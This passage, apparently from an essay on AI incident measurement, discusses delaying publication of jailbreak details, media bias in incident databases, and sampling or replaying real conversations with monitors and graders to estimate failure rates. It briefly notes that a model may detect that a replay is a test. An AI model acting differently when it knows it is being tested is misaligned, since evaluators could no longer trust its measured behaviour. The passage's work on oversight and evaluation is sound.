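A detailed report could also teach people to repeat the attack. Software companies handle a similar danger by fixing a security flaw before they publish the details, and AI companies could do the same with jailbreaks. But some flaws may have no complete fix, and if a company waits several months, the details could come out after the model has been replaced. A company can publish the attack's success rate and the kind of harm straight away, since neither reveals how the attack works.

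The public databases have the opposite problem, because they contain what journalists found interesting. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample of businesses that file with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet, Google's parent. Without usage figures, nobody can tell whether OpenAI's products fail more often than those of smaller rivals or simply have more users and more reporters watching them.

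Compulsory reporting would reduce this bias for the gravest incidents. For everything else, the companies' own logs are a better source than the news.

### Sampling ordinary use

A company can estimate how often a model fails without waiting for complaints, by checking a random sample of real conversations or by replaying them with a new model. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. Evaluations built from real use supply much of what incident reports lack. The company knows how many conversations or tasks it checked and which model version it used, nobody designed the tasks to provoke a failure, and the same monitor checks every one. Astra drew 34 serious flags, which implies a rate between about 0.04% and 0.09%, allowing for chance. Its predecessor drew 73, which implies a rate between 0.11% and 0.17%. Two colleagues with opposite impressions of the models would find it hard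 to dispute which one drew more flags on this kind of work.

Such a sample could also settle the argument about product B. A million randomly chosen conversations with B should contain about five failures, but the analyst, who thought the rate was 0.6 per million, would expect one or none. If five turned up, the analyst would have strong reason to accept that users report far fewer than 80% of failures.

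The same method would help little with product A, which fails once in 40 million conversations, because even a very large sample would probably contain no failures. People have to learn about the rarest failures from incident reports and red-teaming, while sampling is better for common ones. Large samples also depend on automated graders. If a grader wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless conversations, a sample of a million would produce about a thousand false alarms along with product B's five real failures, and a person would have to read every flagged conversation.

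Replayed conversations also differ somewhat from real use. OpenAI regenerated only the last turn and simulated the tools, so the test could miss harm that builds up over a long task, and a model may still detect that a replay is a test. Sampling the released model's real conversations with customers avoids these problems, but it can only find failures after they have reached people.

For now, only the developer can draw these samples, and it chooses which results to publish. An outsider who distrusts the developer may suspect that it picked a quiet week or an easy kind of task. The developer could address this by letting an external evaluator choose the dates, the type of conversation and the definition of failure before anyone looks at the results. Its product staff and its critics would then have a figure that neither side had selected.
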